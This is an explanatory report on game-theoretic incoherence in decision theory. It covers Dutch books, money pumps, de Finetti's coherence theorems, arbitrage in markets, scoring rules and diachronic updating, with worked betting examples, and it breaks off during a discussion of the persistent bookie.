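# Game-theoretic incoherence: when an equally informed opponent can exploit a strategy for a sure gain

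## What it means for a strategy to be incoherent

In decision theory and game theory, a strategy is incoherent when an opponent who knows no more about the world than the player using it could play against it and gain whatever happens. The fault lies in how the player's choices fit together. The idea took shape in the 1920s in work on betting and probability, and philosophers and economists have since applied it to trade, preferences and games with several players.

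In game theory, a game is any situation in which each person's best choice depends on what she expects the others to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the subject in roughly this way. Haggling over a carpet is a game, and so is setting odds on a horse race. The people involved are the players. A strategy is a full rule for what a player does in every situation that can arise, so a standing policy of selling to anyone at $5 is part of a strategy, while one sale at $5 is only a move. A payoff is what a player ends up with, which is money in most of the examples here. A player's information is whatever she knows when she chooses.

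A player's preference ranks one option above another. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, so someone who thinks rain is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain. The standard assumption connecting credences to betting behaviour, as Hájek sets it out in *Dutch Book Arguments*, is that a person with credence 0.5 in heads values a ticket paying $1 on heads at 50 cents and is equally willing to buy or sell it at that price. This is an idealisation, since, as Hájek points out, someone who needs one more dollar for the bus home may sensibly overpay for a chance of getting it.

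With those words in place, the definition fits in a sentence. **A strategy is game-theoretically incoherent if a second player, who knows no more about the world than the first, has a way of playing against it that secures a gain in every possible outcome.**

Suppose a shopkeeper offers to buy a certain lamp for $6 and to sell it for $5. A customer buys the lamp for $5 and sells it back for $6. The shopkeeper has the lamp again but has lost a dollar to the customer. As long as both offers stand, the customer can repeat this until the shopkeeper runs out of money.

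Buying at $6 makes sense if the lamp is worth at least $6, and selling at $5 makes sense if it is worth at most $5. No value of the lamp justifies both, and the customer can work that out without knowing anything about lamps. If the shopkeeper instead buys at $5 and sells at $6, the exploit disappears and she has an ordinary trading margin. Having two prices for one thing is harmless as long as the buying price is not the higher one. Stock-market dealers work this way, quoting one price for buying and another for selling, as Gillies mentions in *The subjective theory*.

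### The second player, the information and the gain

A strategy can be incoherent even if there is no opponent to exploit it. If a shopkeeper's sign gives any customer a way to make a sure profit from her, her strategy is incoherent even if the street is empty and she keeps the sign up for years without losing money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* distinguishes being open to a sure loss from suffering one. A person with badly matched odds may never meet a clever opponent, or may refuse to bet when she does. She may even profit, since an opponent who took the wrong side of every bet would give her the sure gain. Hájek observes that even a bumbling idiot could place the damaging bets by accident.

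Writers disagree about which party to call the bookie. Hájek notes that in most philosophical papers the bookie takes money from a careless bettor, although at a racetrack the bookie posts the odds. Brian Skyrms (1993) follows racetrack usage, so the bookie is the person being tested and faces a cunning bettor. The terms "first player" and "second player" avoid this confusion. The first player is the one whose strategy is being tested, and the second player is the one looking for a profit.

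The second player may know the first player's prices, but he must not know more than she does about the world. Suppose the shopkeeper buys vases at $4 and sells them at $5, and a customer recognises one as an antique for which a collector has promised him $500. He makes $495 because he knows more about antiques than she does, but her prices are still consistent with each other. Without a condition like this, every seller who unknowingly sold something for too little would count as incoherent. How much the second player may know, especially about the first player's plans, is harder to specify.

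Finally, the gain has to be sure. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. Under the standard assumption, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and the same for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. If the second player sells her both, she pays $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather, so the second player is certain to gain 20 cents.

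| Tomorrow | Second player collects | Second player pays out | Second player's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | $1.20 | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| No rain | $1.20 | $1.00 | $0.20 |

If her credences had been 0.4 and 0.4, he would have bought both tickets from her for 80 cents and collected a dollar, again gaining 20 cents whatever the weather. This trick fails only when her two credences add up to 1.

An expected gain is weaker than a sure gain because the opponent can still lose. If the first player charges 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 when a fair coin lands heads, the buyer makes 60 cents on heads and loses 40 cents on tails, an average gain of 10 cents. If she also prices the tails ticket at 60 cents, her prices add up to $1, and the buyer cannot make a sure gain. She has underestimated the chance of heads, but her prices are not incoherent.

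A gain is not sure if even one possible outcome fails to produce it. Lighter (2020), in *to "dutch"*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, quotes a 1932 San Francisco newspaper on the boxing match between Schmeling and Sharkey. A bettor could stake $800 on Schmeling in the East to win $1,000, and stake another $800 on Sharkey in San Francisco. Whichever man won, the bettor would collect $1,000, lose $800 and keep $200. The newspaper added that he would win nothing if the match ended in a draw. Because a draw was possible, the bets offered a good chance of winning $200 at no risk, but not a sure gain in the sense used here.

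Someone also has to decide what belongs on that list. Hájek gives the example of a person who is less than certain that water is H₂O. On the usual philosophical view, water is H₂O in every possible world, so a bet against it is bound to lose. Yet for most of human history nobody could have been blamed for taking that bet, because the loss would have come from ignorance of chemistry. An opponent equally ignorant of chemistry would have no reason to pick the winning side, which is another reason to require equal information.

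### Where the words come from

In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey argued that the laws of probability are laws of consistency for partial beliefs, much as the laws of logic are for full beliefs. He added that anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability could have "a book made against him by a cunning better", meaning a set of bets on which he would lose overall whatever happened.

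Ramsey made that famous remark in passing. His main complaint, in the sentence before, was that such a person's choices would depend on the precise form in which someone offered her the options, which he thought absurd. The shopkeeper fits this description, since she values the lamp at $6 when she buys it and $5 when she sells it. Writing about Ramsey, Skyrms treats the cunning bettor as a dramatic device and the sure loss as a symptom of a deeper incoherence. Other readers have taken the threat of losing money more literally, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is considerable debate about what Ramsey meant to prove.

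The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached the same idea independently. He said he had a complete exposition by April 1928, and Gillies records that he published first, in 1930. Ramsey's paper came out in 1931, a year after his death. De Finetti gave the subject its vocabulary. In a 1937 paper, he called degrees of belief coherent if no set of bets at the corresponding odds guarantees a loss, and incoherent otherwise.

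His way of measuring belief is already structured as a two-player game. In Gillies's version, Mr B names a number *q* for some event, and then Ms A chooses the stake *S*, which may be positive or negative. Mr B pays her *qS* and receives *S* if the event occurs. A negative stake puts him on the other side of the bet. Because he does not know in advance which side he will be on, his best course is to name the number he believes.

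The central result is that betting prices which violate the laws of probability always allow a set of bets that loses in every outcome. This alone would be a weak criticism of violating the laws, because people who obey them might be open to sure losses too. Hájek compares it to warning someone that she will die if she breaks a rule, when everyone who keeps the rule will die as well. The converse theorem rules out sure losses for prices that obey the laws, at least when the number of bets is finite. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved it in 1955.

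Lehman's *On confirmation and rational betting* (1955) is the earliest scholarly work in which historians of the term have found the name "Dutch book". It credits the phrase to bookmakers, who used it for a book that an opponent can beat "no matter what happens". In this report's terms, a Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the first player, that together lose in every outcome. Lighter found an earlier use in an Indiana newspaper of 1894, in a complaint about bookmakers whose odds let their customers get the better of them. By 1902 a Minnesota paper was explaining how to "Dutch" a book by backing every horse in the race.

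Nobody knows why a Dutch book is called "Dutch". Wakker writes in *History of the Term Dutch Book* that he was told Dutch ship insurers of the 19th century combined their policies so as to profit whatever happened, but his informant had no evidence. He also lists a suggestion involving the American gangster Dutch Schultz, who was killed in 1935, but the 1894 newspaper rules this out. Wakker thinks the racetrack is a plausible source, and Lighter's clippings support this.

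A money pump is like a Dutch book, but it uses trades instead of bets. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she considers an improvement. She starts with A and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, and then B for A. She has A again but is 30 cents poorer, and the cycle can repeat. Wakker traces the argument to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who credited the idea to Norman Dalkey.

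"Game-theoretic incoherence" is not a standard term in the literature on Dutch books and money pumps. The closest single word is de Finetti's "incoherent", though most authors apply it to credences and not to strategies in general. Hájek describes a "game-theoretic interpretation" of the Dutch book argument, in which one player announces probabilities and an opponent who has seen them chooses the bets. Economists use "arbitrage" to mean a riskless profit, often from a difference in price between two markets. Nau and McCardle (1990) combined the two traditions in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, proposing that rational players should avoid giving an outside observer any opportunity for arbitrage. They called this requirement on a whole group of players "joint coherence".

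### Coherent and wrong

A coherent player can be badly mistaken about the world. If someone in the Sahara has a credence of 0.99 in rain tomorrow and 0.01 in a dry day, her credences add up to 1, and an opponent who knows no more than she does cannot be sure of beating her. Anyone who has seen a weather forecast can expect to do very well against her. On the subjective theory that Ramsey and de Finetti founded, two perfectly reasonable people with the same evidence may hold quite different credences, and coherence gives no reason to prefer one set of credences to the other.

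De Finetti used to have his students write down betting quotients for Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in. Gillies reports that the porter was nearly always the most successful because he knew more about football than anyone else in the room. A student whose numbers obeyed every law of probability could still have finished behind him.

Coherence doesn't guarantee good financial sense either. Hájek remarks that a sure loss of one penny is much better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. The shopkeeper with the lamp loses a dollar each time a customer notices her sign, but a rival whose prices match perfectly may well go out of business first if she has filled her shop with lamps that nobody wants.

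## Writing the case down as a game

The first step in checking whether a strategy is incoherent is to list what each player could have done, what each knew, and who would have paid whom. Suppose a woman posts prices for two kinds of ticket about tomorrow's 9:15 train. One pays $1 if the train is late and the other pays $1 if it is not. She will buy or sell any number of "late" tickets at 60 cents and any number of "not late" tickets at 70 cents. A man who has seen her prices but knows no more about trains than she does is deciding what to trade.

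An outcome specifies everything that the payments depend on and that neither player controls. ω denotes a single outcome, and Ω denotes the list of all outcomes. For the train, the outcomes are late and not late. If the railway might cancel the train, Ω needs a third outcome, or the tickets need a rule about cancellations.

Let *S* be the set of strategies available to the first player, and let *s* be the one being tested, which here is her pair of prices. Let *T* be the set available to the second player, which includes "sell her one ticket of each kind". In a longer game, a strategy can have branches, such as "sell today, and buy back tomorrow if her price has dropped", as long as the player could write out the whole rule before play begins.

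The man's information limits which strategies are in *T*, because a player can act only on what he has seen by the time he moves. The man has seen the prices but not the train, so *T* does not include "Sell her the 'late' ticket if the train is going to be on time."

Finally, write *G*(*s*, *t*, ω) for the money that passes from the first player to the second when she uses *s*, he uses *t* and the outcome is ω. The amount is relative to a baseline, which for the train is that nobody trades. The strategy *s* is incoherent if

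there is a *t* in *T* and a number ε > 0 such that *G*(*s*, *t*, ω) ≥ ε for every ω in Ω.

The second player needs a single play, chosen before the outcome is known, that wins in every outcome. Having a different winning play for each outcome is not enough, because almost any bet offers that. For example, if someone offers to buy or sell tickets on a fair coin landing heads at 50 cents each, the second player wins by buying if the coin lands heads and by selling if it lands tails, but he has to choose before the toss.

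The number ε is a positive lower bound on the gain. If there are finitely many outcomes and the gain is positive in each, the smallest gain can serve as ε. Requiring a lower bound therefore makes a difference only when there are infinitely many outcomes.

### De Finetti's price game

De Finetti's betting game, in which one person names a number and the other chooses the stake, fits this pattern. In the version that Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, set out, the first player names a price *P*(*X*) for each of several quantities *X* whose values depend on the outcome. The second player then picks a number α for each quantity. If α is positive he buys that many units from her, and if it is negative he sells them to her. On each quantity he gains

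α[*X*(ω) − *P*(*X*)],

and his total gain is the sum. Her prices are coherent if he has no choice of finitely many αs that brings him at least some fixed positive sum in every outcome.

She has agreed in advance to trade in either direction and in any amount, terms that most bookmakers would not accept. De Finetti acknowledged this assumption and the need for a competent opponent. He wrote in 1931 that a person who breaks the rules of probability loses for certain, "provided the opponent knows how to exploit the mistake" (translated by Eaton and Freedman in *Dutch book against some ‘objective’ priors*).

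The train prices are 0.6 for an event *A* and 0.7 for not-*A*. If the second player takes *a* tickets on *A* and *b* tickets on not-*A*, he gains 0.4*a* − 0.7*b* when *A* happens and −0.6*a* + 0.3*b* when it does not.

| Second player sells her | Gain if late | Gain if not late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 "late", 1 "not late" | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| 1 "late", 2 "not late" | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| 1 "late", 3 "not late" | $1.70 | −$0.30 |
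| 1 "late" only | −$0.40 | $0.60 |

In the top row, he collects $1.30 for the pair and pays out $1 whether or not the train is late, so she loses 30 cents either way. The other rows show that badly matched prices don't guarantee him a profit on every trade, so he has to find the right combination.

If she had posted 0.6 and 0.4, his gain would be 0.4(*a* − *b*) when the train is late and −0.6(*a* − *b*) when it is not. These amounts have opposite signs unless both are zero, so no choice of *a* and *b* lets him profit in both cases. Eaton and Freedman give the general reason. If her prices come from a probability distribution, his average gain under that distribution is zero, so his gain cannot be positive in every case.

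The same game yields the rule for conditional probability. Suppose she also sets a price for a ticket on "late, given snow", with the price refunded if it doesn't snow. She prices that ticket at 80 cents, a ticket on snow at 50 cents and a ticket on "snow and late" at 30 cents. The second player buys one "snow and late" ticket from her, then sells her one conditional ticket and eight-tenths of a snow ticket.

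| Tomorrow | "Snow and late" | Conditional ticket | 0.8 of a snow ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, late | +$0.70 | −$0.20 | −$0.40 | +$0.10 |
| Snow, not late | −$0.30 | +$0.80 | −$0.40 | +$0.10 |
| No snow | −$0.30 | $0.00 | +$0.40 | +$0.10 |

None of her three prices looks odd by itself. The gain disappears only when the price of "snow and late" equals the price of snow times the conditional price, which here is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

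Betting odds and game theory share mathematics as well as vocabulary. De Finetti proved that odds which break the laws of probability allow a sure win. In *On a Theorem of De Finetti, Oddsmaking, and Game Theory*, Heath and Sudderth (1972) generalised his theorem and used the result to extend John von Neumann's theorem on the value of a game. Von Neumann had shown that when one player's gain is the other's loss, there is a single amount that one player can secure on average and the other can stop him from exceeding.

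### Shafer and Zheng's market

De Finetti's first player is a person with opinions, whom Shafer and Zheng (2004), in *The Principle of Coherence*, replace with a market. In each round of their game, a player called Market announces opening prices, a player called Investor chooses what to hold, and Market announces closing prices. Investor's capital then changes according to a fixed formula.

They define an "incoherency" as a strategy for Investor that starts with no capital and ends with a strictly positive gain however Market moves. The strategy has to be "internal", meaning that each of Investor's moves depends only on the moves already made in the game, and not on outside information such as a tip from someone at the central bank.

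One example is a forward contract, an agreement to buy something later at a price fixed now. Suppose gold costs $1,000 today, the interest rate for the period is 5 per cent, and Market quotes a forward price of $1,100. Investor borrows $1,000, buys the gold and agrees to sell it forward. When the contract matures, he receives $1,100, repays $1,050 and keeps $50. The later price of gold doesn't affect his profit, because he already owns the gold and has fixed its sale price. If the forward price were below $1,050, he would make the opposite trades. Only a forward price of exactly $1,050 rules out a sure profit.

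Shafer and Zheng's principle of coherence is that there is no incoherency at the start of the game and that Market will not make a move that creates one. The second part is a prediction about Market's moves. In the gold example, the rules allow Market to quote $1,100, but the prediction is that it won't.

Finance textbooks usually use a different principle, the absence of arbitrage. In their models, a probability distribution governs prices, and an arbitrage opportunity is a strategy that starts with no capital and has zero probability of a loss and a positive probability of a gain. Shafer and Zheng use two very small games to show that neither principle implies the other.

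In one game, Investor decides whether to take a free ticket, and then Market decides whether the ticket pays $1 or nothing. Market can always choose to pay nothing, so Investor has no sure gain and Market is coherent. But if there is any chance that Market will pay, taking the ticket is an arbitrage opportunity.

In the other game, Market moves first by announcing whether the ticket pays, and Investor then decides whether to take it. Suppose the probability that Market announces a paying ticket is zero. There is no arbitrage, because Investor has no chance of a gain. But a probability of zero is a weaker assurance than a rule against the announcement. The rules still allow Market to make it, and if it did, Investor could take the ticket and be certain of gaining a dollar.

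Someone judging a strategy needs only the rules of the game and a list of possible outcomes to find an incoherency. To find an arbitrage opportunity in the textbook sense, she also needs to know which outcomes have zero probability, and people may disagree about that.

### How sure the gain has to be

In the second row of the train table, the second player sells one "late" ticket and two "not late" tickets. He gains a dollar if the train is late and nothing if it isn't. As with the bets on Schmeling and Sharkey, he can't lose, but his gain isn't sure.

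*The Fundamental Theorems of Prevision and Asset Pricing* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2006) examines prices that allow only this weaker kind of profit. Suppose someone gives away tickets that pay a dollar if an event happens, and she admits that it could happen. The second player risks nothing by taking one and may collect a dollar. Her price of zero is coherent in de Finetti's sense, because the ticket may turn out to be worthless. But it still creates an arbitrage opportunity by the paper's definition, which requires no loss in any outcome and a gain in some outcomes that matter.

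In the next, stranger case, a ticket pays $1/*n*, where *n* can be any positive whole number. The first player again asks nothing for it. The second player now gains in every outcome, yet the first player's price remains coherent, because the payout can be arbitrarily close to zero and no fixed positive gain is guaranteed. The puzzle disappears with real money, since a payout of less than half a cent rounds to zero.

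Schervish and colleagues prove that incoherent prices always create an arbitrage opportunity. Their result seems to contradict Shafer and Zheng's only because it is about a fixed list of prices, whereas Shafer and Zheng compare rules about how Market will behave and allow for a blunder that is possible but has probability zero.

Vovk (2024), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, weakens the requirement further for a forecaster who issues new probabilities every day. His "gratis gain" comes from a way of betting that never loses and that wins on the events that actually happened. Vovk proves that a sequence of such forecasts alone never yields a gratis gain, however much the probabilities change from day to day, provided that each forecast gives every possibility some chance. The forecaster might have learned something overnight that justified the change. A weather service, for instance, receives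 reports from stations all over the world that don't appear in a record of wet and dry days. A list of what someone did is therefore not enough to show that she is incoherent. One needs the rule she was following, which is why the definition applies to strategies.

Statisticians often use the word "incoherent" in another sense, in which the opponent can lose. Heath and Sudderth (1976), in *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility*, describe a game with a bookie, a gambler and a master of ceremonies. The master of ceremonies picks the value of an unknown quantity θ, generates an observation *x* by a random process that depends on θ, and shows *x* to the other two. The bookie posts odds on θ, the gambler places a finite number of bets, and the master of ceremonies reveals θ. Heath and Sudderth call the bookie's odds incoherent if the gambler has a betting system whose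 expected gain is above some fixed positive amount for every value of θ.

Suppose θ is the type of a coin. One type lands heads three times in four, and the other lands tails three times in four. The master of ceremonies tosses the coin once in front of everybody. The bookie ignores the result and prices a ticket on "heads-type" at 50 cents. The gambler buys the ticket after heads and sells it after tails. He wins 50 cents three times in four, when the toss points to the right type, and loses 50 cents otherwise, so his expected gain is 25 cents for either type of coin.

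The gambler may well lose money, so this is an expected gain and not a sure one. Still, no single starting opinion produces both of the bookie's prices. To be at 50 cents after seeing heads, he must have started out giving heads-type one chance in four, but to be at 50 cents after tails, he must have started at three in four. Heath and Sudderth prove that odds are coherent in their sense exactly when they follow from some prior, meaning a set of probabilities for θ held before the observation.

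The gambler in this game bets after seeing an observation, whereas de Finetti's bets were unconditional. Eaton and Freedman write that some people may see this change as a small variation on de Finetti, while others consider it "a major – and subversive – idea". Judging odds by expected gain makes more people count as incoherent. Statisticians who want their conclusions to depend mainly on the data often use an "uninformative" prior, and one that the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys recommended is popular for problems with several related measurements. Eaton and Freedman construct a lottery whose average value, before anyone sees the data, is at least β under every hypothesis. After seeing the data, whatever they are, a statistician using Jeffreys's prior would sell the same lottery for a lower price, α. Eaton (2008), in *Dutch book in simple multivariate normal prediction*, found the same fault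 in several other well-known methods for this prediction problem.

None of these statisticians is certain to lose on any one occasion. A gambler would have to play many rounds against them to be nearly sure of a profit. The criticism of them is therefore weaker than the criticism of the woman with the train tickets, and using the same word for both without noting the difference would be misleading.

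### A way to avoid the loss

The rules of a game can guarantee one player a gain whatever strategy the other adopts. Suppose the rules require the first player to pay the second $1 and then post prices. The second player can keep the dollar and refuse to trade, so his sure gain is no evidence of a fault in the first player's strategy.

The definition therefore needs a second clause. There must be a *t* that wins for certain against *s*, and also another strategy *s′* in *S*, the safe option, against which no *t* in *T* wins for certain. In the train example, the safe option could be posting 60 and 40 cents, or putting away the tickets if the rules let her.

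A player can have a safe option even when she can't refuse a bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "forced betting", in which a person must post odds and her opponent chooses the size and direction of every bet. By the converse theorem of Kemeny and Lehman, any odds that obey the laws of probability protect her from a sure loss. The second clause requires only one such set of odds.

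Shafer and Zheng's two-part principle separates the same cases. If the game is incoherent at the start, Investor wins however Market plays, so the rules are at fault. If the incoherency arises later because of a move Market could have avoided, that move is at fault.

A player may have a safe option but be unable to tell which one it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone forced to post odds on a statement that is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. The only safe price is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. If she has no idea which is right, 0.5 seems more sensible than picking 1 or 0 at random, although it exposes her to a sure loss. As with the bet on water being H₂O, an opponent who knows no more than she does can't tell which side to take.

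### Forecasts without an opponent

De Finetti objected to his own price game because a player who thinks she can guess her opponent's opinions may adjust her prices accordingly, and they then no longer reflect her beliefs. He proposed a second test that needs no opponent. The player announces a forecast *p* for each quantity *X* and receives a penalty of (*X* − *p*)², known as the Brier score, when she learns the value of *X*. Her forecasts fail the test if some other set of forecasts would have given her a smaller total penalty, by at least a fixed positive amount, in every outcome.

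Here is how the train prices do as forecasts, beside a rival set in which each number is 0.15 lower.

| Forecasts for "late" and "not late" | Penalty if late | Penalty if not late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.70 | 0.650 | 0.450 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.605 | 0.405 |

The rival saves her 0.045 whether or not the train is late. She could have worked this out at home with the door locked.

Squared error also gives her a reason to be honest. If her credence in an event is 0.6 and she announces *q*, her expected penalty is 0.6(1 − *q*)² + 0.4*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − 0.6)² + 0.24. This is smallest when she announces 0.6. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper.

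De Finetti proved that the two tests agree. Any finite set of forecasts that passes one of them passes the other, and the forecasts that pass are exactly those that are averages under some probability distribution. A little algebra shows why the tests go together. For a forecast *p* and a rival *q*,

(*X* − *p*)² − (*X* − *q*)² = 2(*q* − *p*)(*X* − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

The left side is what the rival saves. The first term on the right is what the second player gains in the price game if he trades 2(*q* − *p*) units at price *p*. If the total savings across all the forecasts are positive in every outcome, those trades must gain even more in every outcome, so a better rival gives the second player a winning set of bets. Conversely, if he already has a winning set of αs, moving each forecast a small distance in proportion to its α gives a better rival, because the squared term at the end is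 negligible for a small enough move.

For the train, *q* − *p* is −0.15 on each ticket, so the second player sells 0.3 of each. He gains 0.09, and the rival's saving is 0.09 − 0.045 = 0.045, as in the table.

Schervish and colleagues extend the agreement from squared error to a large family of strictly proper rules. This result supports the view, which Skyrms attributes to Ramsey, that the cunning bettor is a dramatic device. For forecasts, at least, the flaw remains without the bettor. The scoring test doesn't carry over directly to strategies that contain no forecasts to score, such as a shopkeeper's trades or a bargaining policy.

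### Infinitely many bets

De Finetti allowed only finitely many bets at a time, and this restriction can determine whether a player faces a sure loss. Suppose someone is going to pick a positive whole number, and the first player regards no number as likelier than any other. She sets a price of zero for each ticket that pays $1 if a given number is picked, because the same positive price for every ticket would eventually add up to more than $1. Finitely many bets can't guarantee her a loss, because the number picked may be one that the second player hasn't covered. If he can take all the tickets at once, he pays nothing and is certain to collect $1.

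Her credences are finitely additive, meaning that for any finite number of mutually exclusive events, her probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their individual probabilities. They are not countably additive, which would require the same for an infinite sequence of such events. De Finetti thought that coherence required only finite additivity, and Schervish and colleagues point out that he chose his standard of dominance to allow credences that are only finitely additive.

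The philosopher Vann McGee showed in 1999 that an infinite set of bets can guarantee a loss even for a player whose credences are faultless. She tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. On the first bet she loses £1 if the first toss is heads and wins £3 if it is tails. On the second she loses £4 if the first toss is tails and wins £12 if the tosses go heads, tails. On the third she loses £12 after heads, tails and wins £32 after heads, heads, tails, and so on. Each bet is worth £1 to her on average, but together they leave her £1 down in every outcome. If the first toss is tails, she wins £3 on the first bet and loses £4 on the second. If it is heads, she loses £1 on the first bet, and whatever she wins on a later bet she loses on the one after it.

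Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, thinks some infinite sets of bets can still prove something, even though McGee's series leads someone with a reasonable view of a fair coin to a certain loss. The payouts in McGee's series grow without limit, and Lopez-Wild points out that even casinos have limits. He relies on a theorem by David Freedman about infinite series of bets in which the running total always stays within some fixed bound. Bets like these can guarantee a loss for someone whose credences are only finitely additive, but not for someone whose credences are countably additive.

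Lopez-Wild's argument depends on the player having a safe option. If the stakes can grow without limit, she loses whatever her credences are, so the loss doesn't count against her. If the totals are bounded, she can avoid the loss by having countably additive credences, so losing does count against her. The tickets on whole numbers are a bounded case, because the second player's running total is always either nothing or $1. To avoid the loss, the first player would have to give up the idea that all the numbers are equally likely, and it is not obvious that she should.

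Schervish and colleagues show that de Finetti's two tests can also disagree when there are infinitely many forecasts. In the earlier example of the whole-number tickets, a player who forecasts zero for every ticket gets a total penalty of 1, all of it from the number that comes up. A rival who forecasts *q*ₙ for each number *n* gets a penalty of 1 − 2*q*ₙ plus the sum of all his squared forecasts when *n* comes up. To beat her whichever number comes up, he would need every *q*ₙ to be more than half that sum. But if the sum is finite, his forecasts must shrink towards zero, so some forecast will be too small. No rival can therefore beat her on every outcome, although a bettor who could buy every ticket would take a dollar from her each time.

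## Checking that the second player knows no more than the first

Suppose the woman selling train tickets corrects her prices to 60 cents for "late" and 40 cents for "not late". Someone who knows no more about the train than she does can no longer be sure of beating her, but a man who has just telephoned the driver can. If the train is running late, he buys a "late" ticket and makes 40 cents. If it is on time, he buys a "not late" ticket and makes 60 cents.

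Even if her prices obey the laws of probability, he can profit unless she charges $1 for the ticket that will pay and nothing for the other. If a test allowed opponents like him, anyone who admitted the slightest doubt about the train would fail it, and so would anyone who was certain but wrong.

An opponent can also know too much without knowing the result. Suppose a bookmaker sells tickets on three horses at 50, 30 and 20 cents, and each ticket pays $1 if its horse wins. The prices add up to $1, so they are coherent. A customer who knows that the third horse is too lame to finish can buy tickets on the other two for 80 cents and be certain to make 20 cents. He doesn't know which of them will win, but he has ruled out an outcome that the bookmaker can't. A test of her prices has to include every outcome that is possible as far as she knows, including a win for the lame horse.

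### Knowing her prices

The second player may know the first player's strategy, meaning her prices and, in a longer game, how she will change them. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, points out that if the exploiter knows the first player's probabilities, the two are equally informed only if she knows them too. A shopkeeper with a price list meets this condition, but people are often unsure how strongly they believe something. Immanuel Kant noticed this in the 18th century, writing that a man may assert something with complete confidence and bet one ducat on it, then balk at betting ten and realise for the first time that he could be mistaken.

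An opponent who had watched such a man for years might predict his bets better than he could himself. This report's definition allows that advantage because it comes from knowing the man's strategy. Still, a loss he could have worked out himself is better evidence of a fault in his reasoning than one that only a close observer could have predicted.

### Lewis's argument about changing one's mind

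The second player's knowledge of the first player's strategy matters most when the first player will learn something during the game. Under the usual rule for learning, conditionalization, a person who learns *E* and nothing else should set her new credence in *A* equal to her old credence in *A* given *E*. In the early 1970s the philosopher David Lewis devised a diachronic Dutch book (one whose bets come at different times) against anyone who plans to follow a different rule.

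Let *E* be snow tonight and *A* a late train tomorrow. This time the woman's credence in snow is 0.5 and her credence in a late train given snow is 0.6. However, her rule is to have a credence of only 0.5 in a late train once she has seen snow. The second player makes two trades this evening and possibly one more in the morning:

1. He sells her a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the train is late, with the price refunded if it doesn't snow.
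2. He pays her 5 cents for a ticket worth 10 cents if it doesn't snow.
3. If it has snowed by morning, he pays her 50 cents for an ordinary "late" ticket.

After snow, the ticket he sold and the ticket he bought pay the same amount, whatever happens with the train. He sold one for 60 cents and bought the other for 50, so he gains 10 cents on the two tickets.

| Tonight | "Late" tickets | Bet against snow | Second player's gain |
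|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | +$0.10 | −$0.05 | +$0.05 |
| No snow | $0.00 | +$0.05 | +$0.05 |

The sure gain is the 10-cent gap between her two prices multiplied by her credence in snow. If her rule raised the morning price to 70 cents, he would buy the first "late" ticket, sell the second, keep the same bet against snow, and gain the same amount. She is safe only if her morning price is 60 cents, as updating by conditional probability requires.

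He meets the information condition. In the evening he knows her credences and her rule but nothing about the weather that she doesn't know, and in the morning they can both look out of the window. If he had read a forecast before offering the bet against snow, the argument would not show that her strategy is incoherent.

The argument also requires her to have a rule that he can predict. Suppose that after snow she might price a "late" ticket at 50 cents or at 70 cents, and neither of them can tell which. He makes the same two trades in the evening. If it snows and her price turns out to be 70 cents, buying the ticket back costs him 10 cents more than he sold it for, and with the 5 cents he lost on the bet against snow, he is down 15 cents. If he doesn't buy it back, he loses 45 cents in total when the train is late. If he had bought the first "late" ticket from her instead of selling it,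 the plan would fail in the same way when her price fell to 50 cents. He may still have a good chance of a profit, but he can't be sure of one.

Changing one's mind unpredictably is safer than following a slightly faulty rule, odd as that may seem, because Lewis's argument is a criticism of a rule and so does not apply to a player who has none.

She may be open to a different exploit, though, if she is willing to bet on her own future opinions. The principle of Reflection says that a person's present credence in *A*, given that her future credence in it will have a certain value, should equal that value. Bas van Fraassen proved that anyone who violates this principle is open to a diachronic Dutch book, and Rabinowicz works through an example from David Christensen. In it, a woman thinks there is a one in five chance that her credence in *A* will fall to 0.5 or below by tomorrow. She also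 thinks that if this happens, *A* will still have a probability of 0.75.

She therefore pays $1 for a ticket worth $5 if her credence falls. She also pays $15 for a ticket worth $20 if *A* is true, with a refund if her credence doesn't fall. If it stays above 0.5, she loses the dollar and gets the $15 back. If it falls, she makes $4 on the first ticket, but she is now willing to sell a $20 ticket on *A* for $10, which is $5 less than she paid. Either way she loses $1. The second player needs only her present credences and some way for both of them to observe her later one, so he doesn't have to predict how her opinion will change.

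Rabinowicz doubts that everyone ought to obey Reflection. A person may have good reason to expect her judgement to get worse, like a driver who knows that after three drinks she will feel perfectly sober. She would be foolish to adopt that opinion in advance, even though distrusting it leaves her open to a sure loss.

### When she knows his plan

If both players know the same things, the woman with the train tickets may know what the second player intends. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that she would then foresee the loss and refuse the evening trades. According to Rabinowicz, Skyrms answered them with a persistent bookie, who makes the morning offer whether or not she has traded in the evening.

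Suppose the second player also pays her one cent for each trade she accepts. If she refuses both evening trades and it snows, she will still sell him a "late" ticket in the morning, for 51 cents including the bonus. This evening she values that ticket at 60 cents given snow, so, allowing for the chance that it doesn't snow, her expected loss from the sale is 4.5 cents. The evening trades are fair by her present credences, so the two cents in bonuses would cut her expected loss to 2.5 cents. She therefore accepts both, and the second player makes 2 cents if it snows and 3 cents if it doesn't.

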